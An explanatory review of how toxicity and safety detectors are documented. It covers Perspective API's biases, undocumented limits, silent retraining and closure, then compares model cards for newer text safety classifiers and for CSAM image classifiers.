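| A website with few moderators | Publish everything below 0.9 and hold the rest for review |
| A publisher with many moderators | Review everything, with extra time for scores between 0.3 and 0.7 |
| Social scientists studying harassment | Try 0.7 or 0.9 |
| Researchers filtering toxic text out of their data | 0.9 or 0.95, because lower thresholds increase the risk of bias |

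The last two rows matter for any judgement about blame, because Jigsaw supported research uses of its moderation tool by offering settings for researchers.

According to the copied pages, between three and ten annotators tagged each training comment, and its label was the fraction who found it toxic, so six out of ten gave 0.6. With only three annotators, one person's opinion changes the label by about 0.33. The pages likewise describe a score of 0.9 as meaning that nine out of ten people would consider the comment toxic.

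That interpretation is hard to reconcile with a 2017 release note in which, according to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw described normalising the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half harmless. Suppose a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance of toxicity in such a dataset, or odds of 9 to 1. In Dixon and colleagues' Wikipedia test set, only 9.6% of comments were toxic. Those odds would have to be multiplied by 0.096/0.904, which makes them slightly under 1 to 1, so the same score would mean a chance of about 49%. A score of 0.7 would mean about 20%. A researcher who read the scores as probabilities could greatly overestimate how much toxicity a website contained.

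### What 241 papers did with it

Hartmann and colleagues searched three academic databases to find out how researchers had used Perspective. They retrieved the full text of 397 papers, kept the 229 that had used or studied the service, and found 12 more by following citations. The lead author sorted the papers by hand and used a language model as a cross-check. The two sets of results matched on the type of use in about 80% of cases, and the lead author went back to the papers for the rest.

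| Use of Perspective | Papers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As a baseline, to compare with other detectors | 83 | 34% |
| Grading the output of language models | 61 | 25% |
| Measuring online discussion in social science | 50 | 21% |
| Filtering training text for language models | 29 | 12% |
| Criticism of Perspective itself | 18 | 7% |

The shares are only a rough guide to research as a whole. Half of the records in the initial search came from an archive of language-technology papers, and more than 1,400 documents on Google Scholar had mentioned Perspective by January 2024.

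Perspective was itself being tested in the 83 baseline papers. Another 140 papers used it as a measurement tool, so its errors carried over into their findings. Hartmann and colleagues argue that nobody had validated it for this role. Even good results in the baseline papers would not have validated it. If a benchmark used Jigsaw's own annotation scheme, a high score showed only that the model had learned the scheme, not that the scheme captured toxicity.

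Some of the 50 social-science papers measured toxic language, as Jigsaw intended. Others used the identity-attack score as a stand-in for hate speech and usually acknowledged the difference. Hartmann and colleagues worry most about the papers that set out to study hate speech or political incivility but used the toxicity score without comment. The review doesn't count the papers of each kind, so it is unclear how common this last practice was.

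Using Perspective both to filter a language model's training data and to grade the model's output can hide the tool's bias. Suppose Perspective scores harmless sentences in African American English too high. A developer who filters with Perspective deletes those sentences, so the model learns less of the dialect. Perspective then gives the model's output low scores, partly because the model rarely writes in that dialect, and the filter appears to have worked. Jigsaw had warned about bias in filtering, but the copied pages have no advice about grading language models, which was twice as common as filtering in the review.

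### What Jigsaw left out

While studying music on a cybercrime forum for *Hacker's Paradise*, Talas and Hutchings found that Perspective processed only the first 501 characters of the lyrics they submitted. Hartmann and colleagues confirm that Jigsaw's published documentation omits this limit. The copied developer pages even describe the summary score as covering the entire comment.

A limit of 501 characters is roughly 80 or 90 words. It doesn't affect ordinary tweets, but a 2,000-character forum post could open politely, end with a death threat, and be scored only on its opening. Researchers could easily have split long texts into pieces if they had known about the limit. Because they didn't, any study that submitted long posts whole probably missed some abuse.

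A less obvious omission was that annotators were given a broader definition of toxicity than the public one. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is also likely to make someone leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues found that under the annotators' instructions, which were partly available online, either condition was enough. Conversation AI's research page is closer to the instructions, because it describes comments that people called "toxic" or likely to make them leave.

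The difference could be large. If 30 of 100 comments are rude, 20 are likely to drive readers away, and 12 are both, then 12 are toxic by the definition and 38 by the instructions. Hartmann and colleagues also cite a field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues in which removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. If rude comments often keep readers around, a model that learned from the instructions will flag many comments that don't meet the published definition. Anyone who looked up both documents could have spotted the inconsistency, but Jigsaw didn't point it out to users who read only the definition.

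The gap is best measured for German. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2024) used Perspective to score about 2.7 million randomly sampled tweets from European countries. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median score was 0.075 in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, against 0.023 elsewhere. To test whether German speakers were simply ruder, they machine-translated 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions. The German versions scored higher, by a median of 0.085. Italian tweets and their English translations scored almost the same.

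Machine translation can soften insults, which would also make the English versions look milder. To check this, Nogara and colleagues translated Italian tweets into both German and English, and got similar results. They also found that German summaries of 12,279 Wikipedia topics scored higher than English summaries of the same topics. These tests make a fault in the model much more likely than a difference in manners.

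The median gap was only 0.085, but it was much larger for tweets with high German scores, which are the ones moderators act on. A website that automatically removed tweets scoring above 0.7 would have removed ten times more tweets in German than in English translation. The problem also affects comparisons between countries. Nogara and colleagues mention that Hoseini and colleagues, using Perspective, found German messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory more toxic than English ones. Some or all of that difference may come from the detector.

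Jigsaw listed German among its supported languages on a page that did not warn that scores might not be comparable. AlgorithmWatch's test sentence had already scored much higher in German than in English. Nogara and colleagues could not find the cause. More than 10% of the results from German-speaking countries shared a handful of scores, identical to eight decimal places. This suggests a technical fault, but no particular words or characters explained the repeated scores. According to the copied pages, Jigsaw translated labelled English comments to train the model for languages with little data, but the pages do not name those languages.

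Other biases were equally hard to explain because Jigsaw published so little about its annotators. Goyal and colleagues found that annotators' identities can affect the labels they give. Outsiders could show that the model flagged too much African American English, but couldn't tell whether the cause was the annotators, their instructions or the choice of comments.

### What users disregarded

Automated moderation is the clearest case of users going against Jigsaw's advice. Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments* documents an add-on for websites' comment sections that warns commenters and rejects comments scoring above a set threshold, 0.8 by default. No person reads the rejected comments unless a moderator later goes through them. Jigsaw had ruled out automated moderation on the 2019 card and repeated the advice elsewhere, so better documentation would probably not have changed much.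 Holding the same comments for review would have followed the advice.

Researchers often departed from the suggested thresholds too. RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used collection of text for testing whether language models produce toxic output, counts any text scoring above 0.5 as toxic. According to the copied pages, 0.5 is in the middle of the range where Jigsaw considered the model uncertain and told moderators to look more closely. Hartmann and colleagues add that many papers didn't report their threshold at all, so readers couldn't tell how strict the test was.

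Jigsaw also disclosed that Perspective ignores context. According to the copied pages, a developer could send the article or comment that someone was replying to, but the scores would stay the same. Jigsaw's *Research* lists a study which found that context can make a comment seem either more or less toxic, and that many labels flip when annotators cannot see it. This is a serious limitation for anyone studying people who quote an insult to condemn it or who use a reclaimed slur among friends, and Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective gets both wrong. Most classifiers of the period also ignored context, and the study that Jigsaw lists found that adding it did not seem to improve them, so it would be unfair to single out Perspective.

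The use of toxicity scores to measure political incivility is harder to classify. Hartmann and colleagues name *Incivility is rising among American politicians on Twitter* (Frimer and colleagues, 2023) as a paper that used the toxicity score without acknowledging the mismatch between toxicity and incivility. They also report a test by Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025), who compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of Congress with people's judgements of whether the tweets were uncivil. The highest F1 at any threshold was 0.33.

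F1 combines precision and recall into one figure, twice their product divided by their sum, and is low if either is low. A detector that caught 80% of uncivil tweets but was right in only 21% of its flags would get 0.33. The hypothetical detector with a recall of 80% and a precision of 47% has an F1 of 0.59. Uncivil tweets must have been fairly scarce, because a threshold of zero, which flags every tweet, would beat 0.33 if more than about 20% of the tweets were uncivil. Scarcity lowers precision for any detector, which explains part of the poor result. But a researcher who wants to count uncivil tweets in Congress faces the same scarcity, so the result is still a good reason not to use Perspective for this purpose.

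Perspective had similar problems with broadcast news. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) compared its scores with people's ratings of three American news programmes. People saw significant differences in civility between the programmes, but Perspective could not reliably tell them apart. A common error was treating the mention of an identity as a sign of incivility. This matters especially in American politics, where speakers often refer to groups.

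The choice of measure can also change a study's conclusions. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) examined parliamentarians' tweets from 2017 to 2022 with a different measure of incivility, then repeated the analysis with Perspective. The second analysis reproduced the results for populist parties and for parties in government, but not the rise over time. The paper attributes this to Perspective's known limitations across time and languages. The German findings make that explanation plausible, but it is also possible that one kind of incivility rose and another did not.

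On balance, these researchers had enough information to see the mismatch, because Jigsaw's definition of toxicity was public and did not mention politics. But Jigsaw shares some of the responsibility, because it recommended thresholds to social scientists who studied harassment and could have stated clearly, in one more sentence, which related topics the score did not measure.

### What went out of date

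The 2019 card describes a convolutional network from 2017. In 2022, Jigsaw's *A New Generation of Perspective API* presented a different architecture, a single model for all languages that reads text character by character, so the charts on the 2019 card no longer applied. The paper reported better results than strong baselines on tests that included disguised spelling and hate expressed in emoji. Rosenblatt, Piedras and Wilkins then wrote a new set of difficult examples for *Critical Perspectives* and found "troubling shortcomings" in several categories.

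A new card can describe a replacement model, but Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without telling users each time. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by rescoring old text. They started with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences from the web, each split into a prompt and a continuation. Its creators had scored the sentences before September 2020, and the new scores were from February 2023.

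The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper's text gives 49%). About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to harmless and only 232 went the other way. The creators had also chosen the full sentences so that 25,000 scored above 0.75, and only 5,228 still did. Some of the largest changes involved prompts like these:

| Prompt | Original score | Score in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
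| Introduction to Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| Beginning of a definition of arthropods | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Question about developing an internet-connected product | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Complaint containing a misspelled obscenity | 0.21 | 0.91 |

In all four cases the later score is better. Retraining had evidently removed some absurd mistakes, which would have helped websites that used Perspective for moderation. But it caused a problem for research, because old and new scores were no longer comparable.

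Language-model rankings show how this could mislead people. HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford, scored each model's output when the model joined and kept the result, so models that joined later were scored by a more lenient detector. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of all 37 models in April 2023, when HELM was less than six months old. The share of toxic output changed for 13 models, and 24 moved in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd because its share of toxic output fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, although its text was the same. The top-ranked models, which were the least toxic, barely moved. Many of the others had such similar results that a small change in the detector reordered them.

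The same effect could make a new method look better than it was. UDDIA, a technique for making language models less toxic, came out a few months before the rescoring, and its paper took the figures for other methods from an earlier publication. One of UDDIA's toxicity measures was 33.2% in the paper and 23.6% after rescoring. The other methods' scores had also fallen, but by different amounts, so UDDIA looked worse relative to most of them than it had on publication. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers record the date of scoring, publish the text they scored and rescore earlier work before comparing it with their own. For benchmarks, they suggest rescoring a fixed set of sentences whenever a new model is added, and rescoring the older models if the scores for those sentences have changed.

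Jigsaw announced changes to Perspective in an online group, where it also warned that it could not announce every update and that scores might change without notice. Researchers who read this warning still did not know when the scores might change or by how much. Perspective also had no public version number, and users could not request an older version. A model card describes one version of a model, as Mitchell and colleagues intended. Because the service's replies did not include a version number, users could not tell which card, if any, applied to a given score.

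### How open Jigsaw was

Hartmann and colleagues repeat several complaints about secrecy from *The fabrics of machine moderation*, Bernhard Rieder and Yarden Skop's 2021 study of Perspective. Jigsaw required researchers and companies to apply for access but did not explain how it judged the applications. It defined scores such as insult and threat in one sentence each, without explaining how they differed or related to toxicity. It left the annotation process largely undocumented, though the copied developer pages give the number of annotators per comment and name two of the companies that supplied them.

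Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* states that the company "publicly shared our evaluations, training data and benchmarks". Jigsaw released millions of labelled comments, but according to Conversation AI's page, the models learned from more comments than the public datasets contain, because some contributors did not want theirs released. Outsiders could therefore study some of the training data but not reproduce the model.

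Hartmann and colleagues concede that their review may be harsh on Perspective, and they warn against concluding that it was worse than tools nobody can inspect. Jigsaw published model cards, datasets and tests of Perspective's bias, so the tool's failures are unusually well documented, and no comparable evidence exists for its closed competitors. Hartmann and colleagues also cite a 2025 comparison by Tonneau and colleagues in which Perspective performed very poorly at finding hate speech in real tweets but still beat academic models.

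This is a fair defence, and Jigsaw's early publications on identity terms are the best example of it. It fits the later discoveries less well. Talas and Hutchings, Nogara and colleagues, and Pozzobon and colleagues all found problems by sending text to the service and examining the scores, with little help from the documentation. Access to the model mattered more for finding these faults, and the researchers had that access because Perspective was free and accepted millions of texts.

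Perspective came closest to a success in the use that Jigsaw, its developer, recommended, which was assisting human moderators. Jigsaw reports that The New York Times, whose moderators worked with Perspective's scores, was able to triple the number of articles open to comments. That figure doesn't measure how many harmless comments the moderators rejected. Still, they could overrule a bad score, whereas a researcher who scored a million tweets could not check each one.

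### The closure

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind. It stopped accepting requests for access after February 2026 and is not offering users direct help moving to another detector.

To preserve what they could of Perspective's output, Hartmann and colleagues scored 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets with it between May and August 2026 and released the results. Their archive includes RealToxicityPrompts, nearly two million Civil Comments and about 89,000 template sentences from Dixon and colleagues. Researchers could therefore still repeat the 2019 card's identity-term test on one of Perspective's last versions and compare the results with those for versions 1 and 6.

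The archive contains scores and record numbers but not the texts. Researchers must get those from the original datasets, and some social media posts may have disappeared by the time they do. The service had no version number, so Hartmann and colleagues could record only the time of each request. They cannot rule out that Jigsaw changed the model during those three months.

After the closure, nobody will be able to score new text with Perspective. A researcher who suspects bias against a dialect or group that the 77 datasets barely cover will be unable to test for it. Researchers also won't be able to check an old study by rescoring its texts unless those texts are in the archive, and even then the scores will come from the 2026 model. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions for each language, the annotation guidelines and its remaining data on the distribution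 of scores. Without that release, researchers will probably never learn why German text scored so high.

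## Cards for text detectors that came after Perspective

People who need to replace Perspective can choose from several detectors that they download and run themselves. A downloaded model stays the same until its user replaces it, so its card is more likely to stay accurate than Perspective's was. One of these detectors was trained on the comments that Jigsaw released.

### Detoxify

Laura Hanu built Detoxify at Unitary, a company that works on detecting harmful content, by training three models on data from contests that Jigsaw ran in 2018, 2019 and 2020. The "original" model was trained on Wikipedia comments, the "unbiased" one on Civil Comments, and the "multilingual" one on both. One card, Unitary's *Detoxify*, covers all three. It has no date but gives 2020 as the year to cite.

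The main warning in Unitary's card is that the models will probably classify a comment as toxic if it contains words associated with profanity or insults, "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author", even if the author is joking or being self-deprecating. Unitary adds that this could lead to bias against vulnerable minority groups, but it doesn't name the groups or give an error rate. A website could test the warning about swearing by collecting 100 harmless comments that contain swear words and counting how many the detector flags.

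Detoxify also inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Up to ten annotators rated each comment as very toxic, toxic, hard to say or not toxic. The card's definition of a toxic comment is almost the same as Perspective's, but it also covers comments that might make readers stop sharing their own views. Someone who distrusts Perspective's definition will therefore gain little by switching to Detoxify. Detoxify may also inherit the mismatch that Hartmann and colleagues found between that definition and the annotators' instructions.

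Unitary's "unbiased" model scored 0.936 on the 2019 contest's bias measure, against 0.947 for the winner. The measure combines overall AUC and results for nine groups, including Muslims, white people and people with a mental illness, into one number, so readers can't see which group had the worst results. Unitary does publish the program that calculates the score. The measure includes only groups with more than 500 test examples and leaves out transgender people.

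A notice at the top of the page warns that the models there give different results from those in Unitary's software library, and recommends the library. The card doesn't make clear which set the published scores are for. People downloaded the "unbiased" model from the page about 75,000 times in one month.

### Six cards compared

Many newer detectors are safety filters, which check what people type into a chatbot and what it replies. Meta's Llama Guard 4 sorts unsafe text into 14 categories, such as hate and violent crimes. NVIDIA's *Llama Guard 4 12B* (2025) lists a release date of 29 April 2025. Project-free-llama's *Llama Guard 4 12B* reproduces Meta's card. Google's *ShieldGemma* describes a filter for four kinds of harm.

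The other three detectors can apply rules that their users write. OpenAI documents gpt-oss-safeguard in a short card, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, and a longer technical report, *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025). NVIDIA documents its detector in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), and Zentropi documents its own in *CoPE-B-A4B*.

| Detector and date | Intended use | Unsuitable uses | Training data | Annotators | Results by group | Results by language | Version |
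| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detoxify, undated (cites 2020) | Research, fine-tuning, helping moderators | Multilingual model: languages other than its seven | Jigsaw's contest data | Up to ten per comment, no demographics | One combined bias score | One combined score | Three named models, no numbers |
| Llama Guard 4, April 2025 | Filtering chatbot prompts and replies | No list, but cautions about categories that need current facts | Data from two earlier versions, plus multilingual and multi-image data | "Expert" annotators wrote some of the multilingual data | None | English, and an average for seven others | 4 |
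| ShieldGemma, 2024 | Filtering chatbot prompts and replies | Those banned by Google's general policy | Synthetic data and public datasets | Not described | "Met internal guidelines", no figures | English only | Three sizes, built on Gemma 2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, October 2025 | Classifying text under a supplied policy | Chatting with the public | Not described | Not described | A stereotype test in chat | 14 languages, tested in chat | Research preview, two sizes |
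| Nemotron 3.5, June 2026 | Filtering text and images, with optional custom policies | No list | Real and synthetic data, some machine-translated | People and AI models, no demographics | None on the main card | Averages across languages | 1.2 |
| CoPE-B-A4B, May 2026 | Labelling content, filtering chatbots, scoring posts | Surveillance; high-stakes moderation without human review | Public internet forums | Labelling with help from language models | None, bias evaluation "still ongoing" | None, optimised for US English | Second generation |

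None of the six main cards shows how well the detector classifies text about each group separately, although the 2019 Perspective card did this for identity terms. Google states that ShieldGemma met internal guidelines, which readers cannot check. NVIDIA was more candid about an earlier model, *Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B*, reporting that bias was "not explicitly measured" and that no affected groups took part in design or testing. OpenAI used BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when answering questions, but a model could do well on BBQ and still flag "I am a gay man" as hate speech.

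The results by language are better, but still hard to use. Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of unsafe replies in English, with a false positive rate of 11%. Across seven other languages, it caught only 43% on average, with a false positive rate of 3%. A developer in Thailand can't tell whether Thai is above or below the average. OpenAI lists languages separately, but its test used general-knowledge questions, and it acknowledges that the scores don't directly measure classification. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger model answered 83.5% correctly in German and 60.2% in Yoruba. That gap is a reason to test the detector in Yoruba before relying on it.

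Eight of the ten tables in OpenAI's report describe how gpt-oss-safeguard behaves in chat, a use OpenAI advises against. OpenAI had a good reason to run these tests, since anyone can download the model and turn it into a chatbot. But the report gives less information about the model's recommended use than about chat.

Nemotron 3.5 shows why the version number matters. NVIDIA's June 2026 card is for version 1.2, which supports 12 languages and custom policies. A second page, also called *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model*, is for version 1.1, lists nine languages and doesn't mention custom policies. On XSTest, a public benchmark, version 1.2 judged prompts with 85% accuracy and version 1.1 with 75%. A developer who found only the second page might reject the detector for lacking a feature that it now has.

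### A policy supplied with each comment

In a traditional detector, the definition of harm is built in during training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier never sees the policy behind its labelled examples, so changing the policy means training it again. The newer method works like this:

1. The deployer (the website or company that runs the detector) writes a policy in ordinary language.
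2. For each comment, the deployer's software combines the policy, the comment and an instruction to judge the comment by the policy.
3. A language model processes the combined text. gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning first, while CoPE-B-A4B goes straight to the verdict.
4. The model outputs its verdict. CoPE-B-A4B outputs 1 if the comment breaks the policy and 0 if it doesn't. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes software that asks for "VIOLATION" or "SAFE" instead.
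5. The deployer's software publishes the comment, hides it or sends it to a moderator.

If the verdicts are poor, the deployer can edit the policy and try again without retraining the model. A games forum could flag posts about cheating, and a shopping site could flag reviews that look fake.

For this to work, the model has to follow the policy even when the policy conflicts with what it learned about harm. Zentropi trained CoPE-B-A4B on the same texts with opposite labels under different policies, so memorising which texts were harmful would not have helped.

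### One comment under two policies

Suppose a gay man writes "Happy birthday, you old queen" to a friend. An LGBTQ forum and a school's message board run the same detector with different policies.

| | LGBTQ forum | School message board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy | Flag insults meant to hurt, but allow reclaimed words and teasing between friends | Flag slang for a person's sexual orientation, whatever the intent |
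| Correct verdict | 0 | 1 |
| If the detector outputs 1 | False positive | Correct |
| If the detector outputs 0 | Correct | False negative |

Neither OpenAI nor Zentropi could say on a card whether this comment is harmful, because each deployer decides that. They also could not count a verdict of 1 as a mistake without knowing which policy applied. The forum's policy is harder to apply, because the detector can't tell that the two men are friends unless the forum gives it some of their earlier messages.

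In an example from NVIDIA's card, Nemotron 3.5 is expected to classify a question about taking supplements to lower cholesterol as unsafe under its default policy, but as safe under a custom policy that allows general health advice.

Zentropi tested its own detector and many others on seven kinds of content, using policies that CoPE-B-A4B had not seen in training. Results for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model and CoPE-B-A4B varied widely:

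| Policy area | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b: precision | Recall | CoPE-B-A4B: precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-harm | 93% | 86% | 91% | 94% |
| Hate speech | 81% | 87% | 86% | 88% |
| Violence | 51% | 56% | 70% | 79% |
| Toxic speech | 46% | 94% | 76% | 85% |

More than 90% of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's self-harm flags were correct, but fewer than half of its toxic speech flags were. Some of this difference may come from the proportion of harmful texts in each test, which the card doesn't report. The comparison with gpt-oss-safeguard-20b may also favour CoPE-B-A4B, because CoPE-B-A4B's training and test examples came from the same internal dataset.

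OpenAI's overall figure for gpt-oss-safeguard is even harder to interpret. The larger model scored 46.3% on an internal test that applied several policies to each text and counted an answer as correct only if every verdict was right. The report doesn't give the number of policies, so readers can't work out how often the model is wrong about a single one. If mistakes on different policies were independent, the score would mean about 86% accuracy on each of five policies, or about 93% on each of ten.

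### What the developer can still report

Developers can still publish results for particular policies, along with the full text of each policy. Zentropi comes closest to doing this, with separate results for seven areas and links to seven sample policies. NVIDIA gives Nemotron 3.5's scores on custom policies for users such as a public prosecutor and a book publisher. Having the model reason before answering raised its score for game development from 0.72 to 0.83 but lowered its score for film production from 0.86 to 0.73. NVIDIA doesn't name the metric, but the mixed results give deployers a reason to test the model both with and without reasoning.

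A card can also report how much a detector's verdicts depend on the wording of its policy. Google warns that ShieldGemma is "highly sensitive" to the user's description of the rules, but gives no measurement. A developer could write one rule in five ways, run the detector with each version on the same 500 comments, and count the comments whose verdict changes. If there were 40, the card would report 8%. Zentropi plans to publish a test of how well its model follows different policies, but that wouldn't measure whether verdicts stay the same, as they should, when only the wording changes.

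Results by language need to cover the language of both the policy and the comment. A Spanish forum might write its policy in Spanish, or in English because the detector handles English better, so a useful table would include both. A related weakness in NVIDIA's card is that all the human-written prompts behind Nemotron 3.5 were in English, and NVIDIA used Google Translate to produce versions in other languages. These translations may contain little of the slang that people use to insult each other in Hindi or Thai.

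The card should name the base model, the general language model that the developer adapted. CoPE-B-A4B and Nemotron 3.5 both come from Google's Gemma family, so they may share some weaknesses. If an AI model labeled the data, readers need to know which model it was, what instructions it had, and how often it agreed with people. NVIDIA names the three models that judged some of its synthetic data but doesn't report how often they agreed with people.

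### What falls to the deployer

Only the deployer can test its own policy on its own comments. NVIDIA warned that Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B might perform worse on very specific policies, told developers to test theirs before use, and advised against making the model the sole decision-maker. A forum could record its test in a few lines:

> We have used Policy 3 with CoPE-B-A4B since 1 March. Two moderators labelled 800 comments that we had not used to write the policy. The detector wrongly flagged 6% of harmless comments overall and 14% of those that mentioned being gay. A moderator reviews every flag.

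The detail about unused comments matters because a deployer can keep editing a policy until it classifies every example correctly, and it can still work badly on new ones. The model's name matters because the same policy can work differently with another version. In Zentropi's tests, precision on sexual content fell from 98% with the previous CoPE model to 69% with the new one, while recall rose from 93% to 98%. Zentropi suggests fixing this by adjusting the policy to match the deployer's own labelled examples. It also advises deployers to revise old policies and reset any confidence thresholds when they switch models.

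OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning can contain invented material that doesn't reflect the policy the model was given. Its explanation for removing a comment could therefore cite a rule that the website doesn't have, so a deployer that shows this reasoning to users should check it.

### Communities' own rules

The best argument for this design is that communities can set their own rules. Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST) promotes free, shared safety software, and its *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* points out that organisations using gpt-oss-safeguard don't have to adopt OpenAI's standards and can change their policies quickly when new harms appear. In the study by Goyal and colleagues, LGBTQ and control annotators gave opposite labels to some comments. This supports the argument, because an LGBTQ forum that sets its own rules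 doesn't have to accept the judgement of whichever annotators a developer hired.

A model that applies a forum's own policy still relies partly on other people's judgement, because it learned to interpret phrases such as "meant to hurt" from text and labels that the forum did not choose. Clear examples in the policy can reduce this influence, and testing the model on the forum's own comments can show how much remains.

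The main objection is that deployers may not test their policies or keep track of changes to them. In its May 2026 announcement about CoPE-B-A4B, ROOST acknowledged that most platforms, especially small ones without safety teams, don't have a library of well-tested policies. This observation comes from people who work with platforms rather than from a survey, but it is plausible because the small communities that would gain most from writing their own rules also have the least time to label hundreds of comments to test them.

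One way to share the work is through the ROOST Model Community, which launched alongside gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 and brings together researchers and safety staff who use open models. It hosts "policy packs", which are ready-made policies for particular harms. One from the Christchurch Call Foundation covers terrorist and violent extremist content. OpenAI announced another, on teenagers' safety, in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). ROOST warns that packs differ in structure and may not work with every setup. Even a well-tested pack would need to be tested again on a forum where people write differently.

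Tracking versions of a policy is easier than evaluating them. ROOST's *Zentropi CoPE*, a guide to connecting the earlier CoPE model to ROOST's software, requires users to create "labeler versions" in Zentropi's system first. Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to Perspective to document and version every design decision, which would include each deployer's policy. A version number can show which policy was in force when a comment disappeared, but not whether the policy worked. ROOST also reports a lack of reliable benchmarks for comparing safety models, and these are harder to create when every deployer can have a different policy.

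A traditional classifier may still be the better choice for a website whose rules rarely change. OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model can be too slow and expensive to run on every post. Internally, OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content its reasoning model examines. Anyone deploying such a system has to test both stages together, because the second never receives the harmful comments that the first misses.

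## Cards for detectors of child sexual abuse images

A forum can test a text detector by labelling a few hundred of its own comments, but an image-sharing website can't test a detector of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) this way, because keeping the test images would be a crime in most countries. The website has to rely on the supplier's figures, and suppliers had published little before OpenAI released a classifier with a model card on 16 November 2026. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) describes the card as the first for any CSAM classifier.

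### Matching known images and classifying new ones

Websites search for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in two ways. The first, perceptual hash matching, finds copies of images that people have already verified as abuse. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, explains that the software turns each upload into a digital fingerprint, or hash, and compares it with the fingerprints of known images. Resizing or compressing an image hardly changes its fingerprint, so the copy still matches. A website needs matching software, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, and a list of fingerprints. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American nonprofit that receives companies' reports of CSAM, offers such lists.

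A match is strong evidence because someone has already examined the original, but new images are not on any list. ROOST attributes much of the new material to generative AI and to sextortion, in which an offender threatens to share someone's intimate images. To find new images, a website needs a classifier that estimates from the picture itself how likely it is to show abuse. Hive's *CSAM Detection* documents one that the company built with Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit. The software converts an image or video into a list of numbers, deletes the file, and uses the numbers to calculate a confidence score for each class.

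*Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) divides these classifiers into two kinds. Some are trained on confirmed abuse images, while others combine two ordinary models to avoid using such images.

| | Hash matching | Proxy method | Classifier trained on abuse images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How it works | Compares an image's fingerprint with a list | Combines a nudity detector with an age estimator | Recognises patterns learned from verified abuse images |
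| Finds new images | No | Yes | Yes |
| What the developer needs | A list of fingerprints | Two models that can learn from legal images | Lawful access to abuse images |

A classifier trained on confirmed material can recognise a broader range of abuse than the proxy method, which misses anything that doesn't fit its two signals. According to François and colleagues, engineers choosing a product typically can't find out which method it uses.

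### Few suppliers and no outside tests

Outsiders discovered many of Perspective's faults by sending it text and examining the scores. They would need abuse images to test an abuse-image classifier this way. Access to the classifiers is also restricted. OpenAI's is free, but ROOST says an organisation must apply and be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. Those conditions are sensible for a website, but few academic researchers could meet them.

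François and colleagues count fewer than five commercial classifiers for new material. Thorn's Safer and Google's Content Safety API account for the overwhelming majority of the outside products that platforms disclose using. These products can overlap. Hive built its classifier with Thorn, and OpenAI was using Thorn's classifier on uploads in September 2025. A website that buys a second product to check the first may therefore be using much the same model twice, and it can't tell without documentation.

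### The call for model cards

On 2 April 2026, François (the founding president of ROOST), Mitchell (who led the original model card paper) and three co-authors called for model cards for child-safety tools. They argue that an engineer who doesn't know how often a classifier misses AI-generated images, or whether it does worse on darker skin, has to guess what threshold to set and how many reviewers to hire. From their own experience, they report that organisations "routinely give up on child safety tools" because they can't evaluate them. They also say that a lack of technical information halted several child-safety programmes in the EU, but they don't name them.

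The card they propose would report results separately for photographs and AI-generated images, and by skin tone, gender, age and region. They also want cards for related detectors. A grooming detector looks for conversations in which someone builds a child's trust in order to abuse them. Its card would state whether the model was trained on real offenders' conversations or synthetic ones, and how it performs in several languages. A self-harm detector has to distinguish discussing self-harm from promoting it. Flagging too much puts young people under surveillance when they are looking for support, while flagging too little misses real crises.

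François and colleagues offer an economic explanation for the missing cards. Hundreds of general-purpose models compete for developers, who prefer the ones they can find reliable information about. Child-safety tools have few sellers and few buyers, and switching between them is expensive, so a supplier loses little by not publishing a card. The explanation is plausible, but the six text detectors compared earlier face plenty of competition, and their main cards still lack results by group.

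### What OpenAI documented

OpenAI's *CSAM Image Classifier Model Card* (2026) covers most of the subjects that Mitchell and colleagues asked for in 2019, including architecture, data, training, evaluation, intended uses and known limitations.

*OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) mentions that organisations use such classifiers to filter uploads, prioritise cases, analyse reported material and identify victims. An investigator searching one suspect's files mainly wants to avoid missing any abuse, and so needs a lower threshold than a website that screens millions of family photographs.

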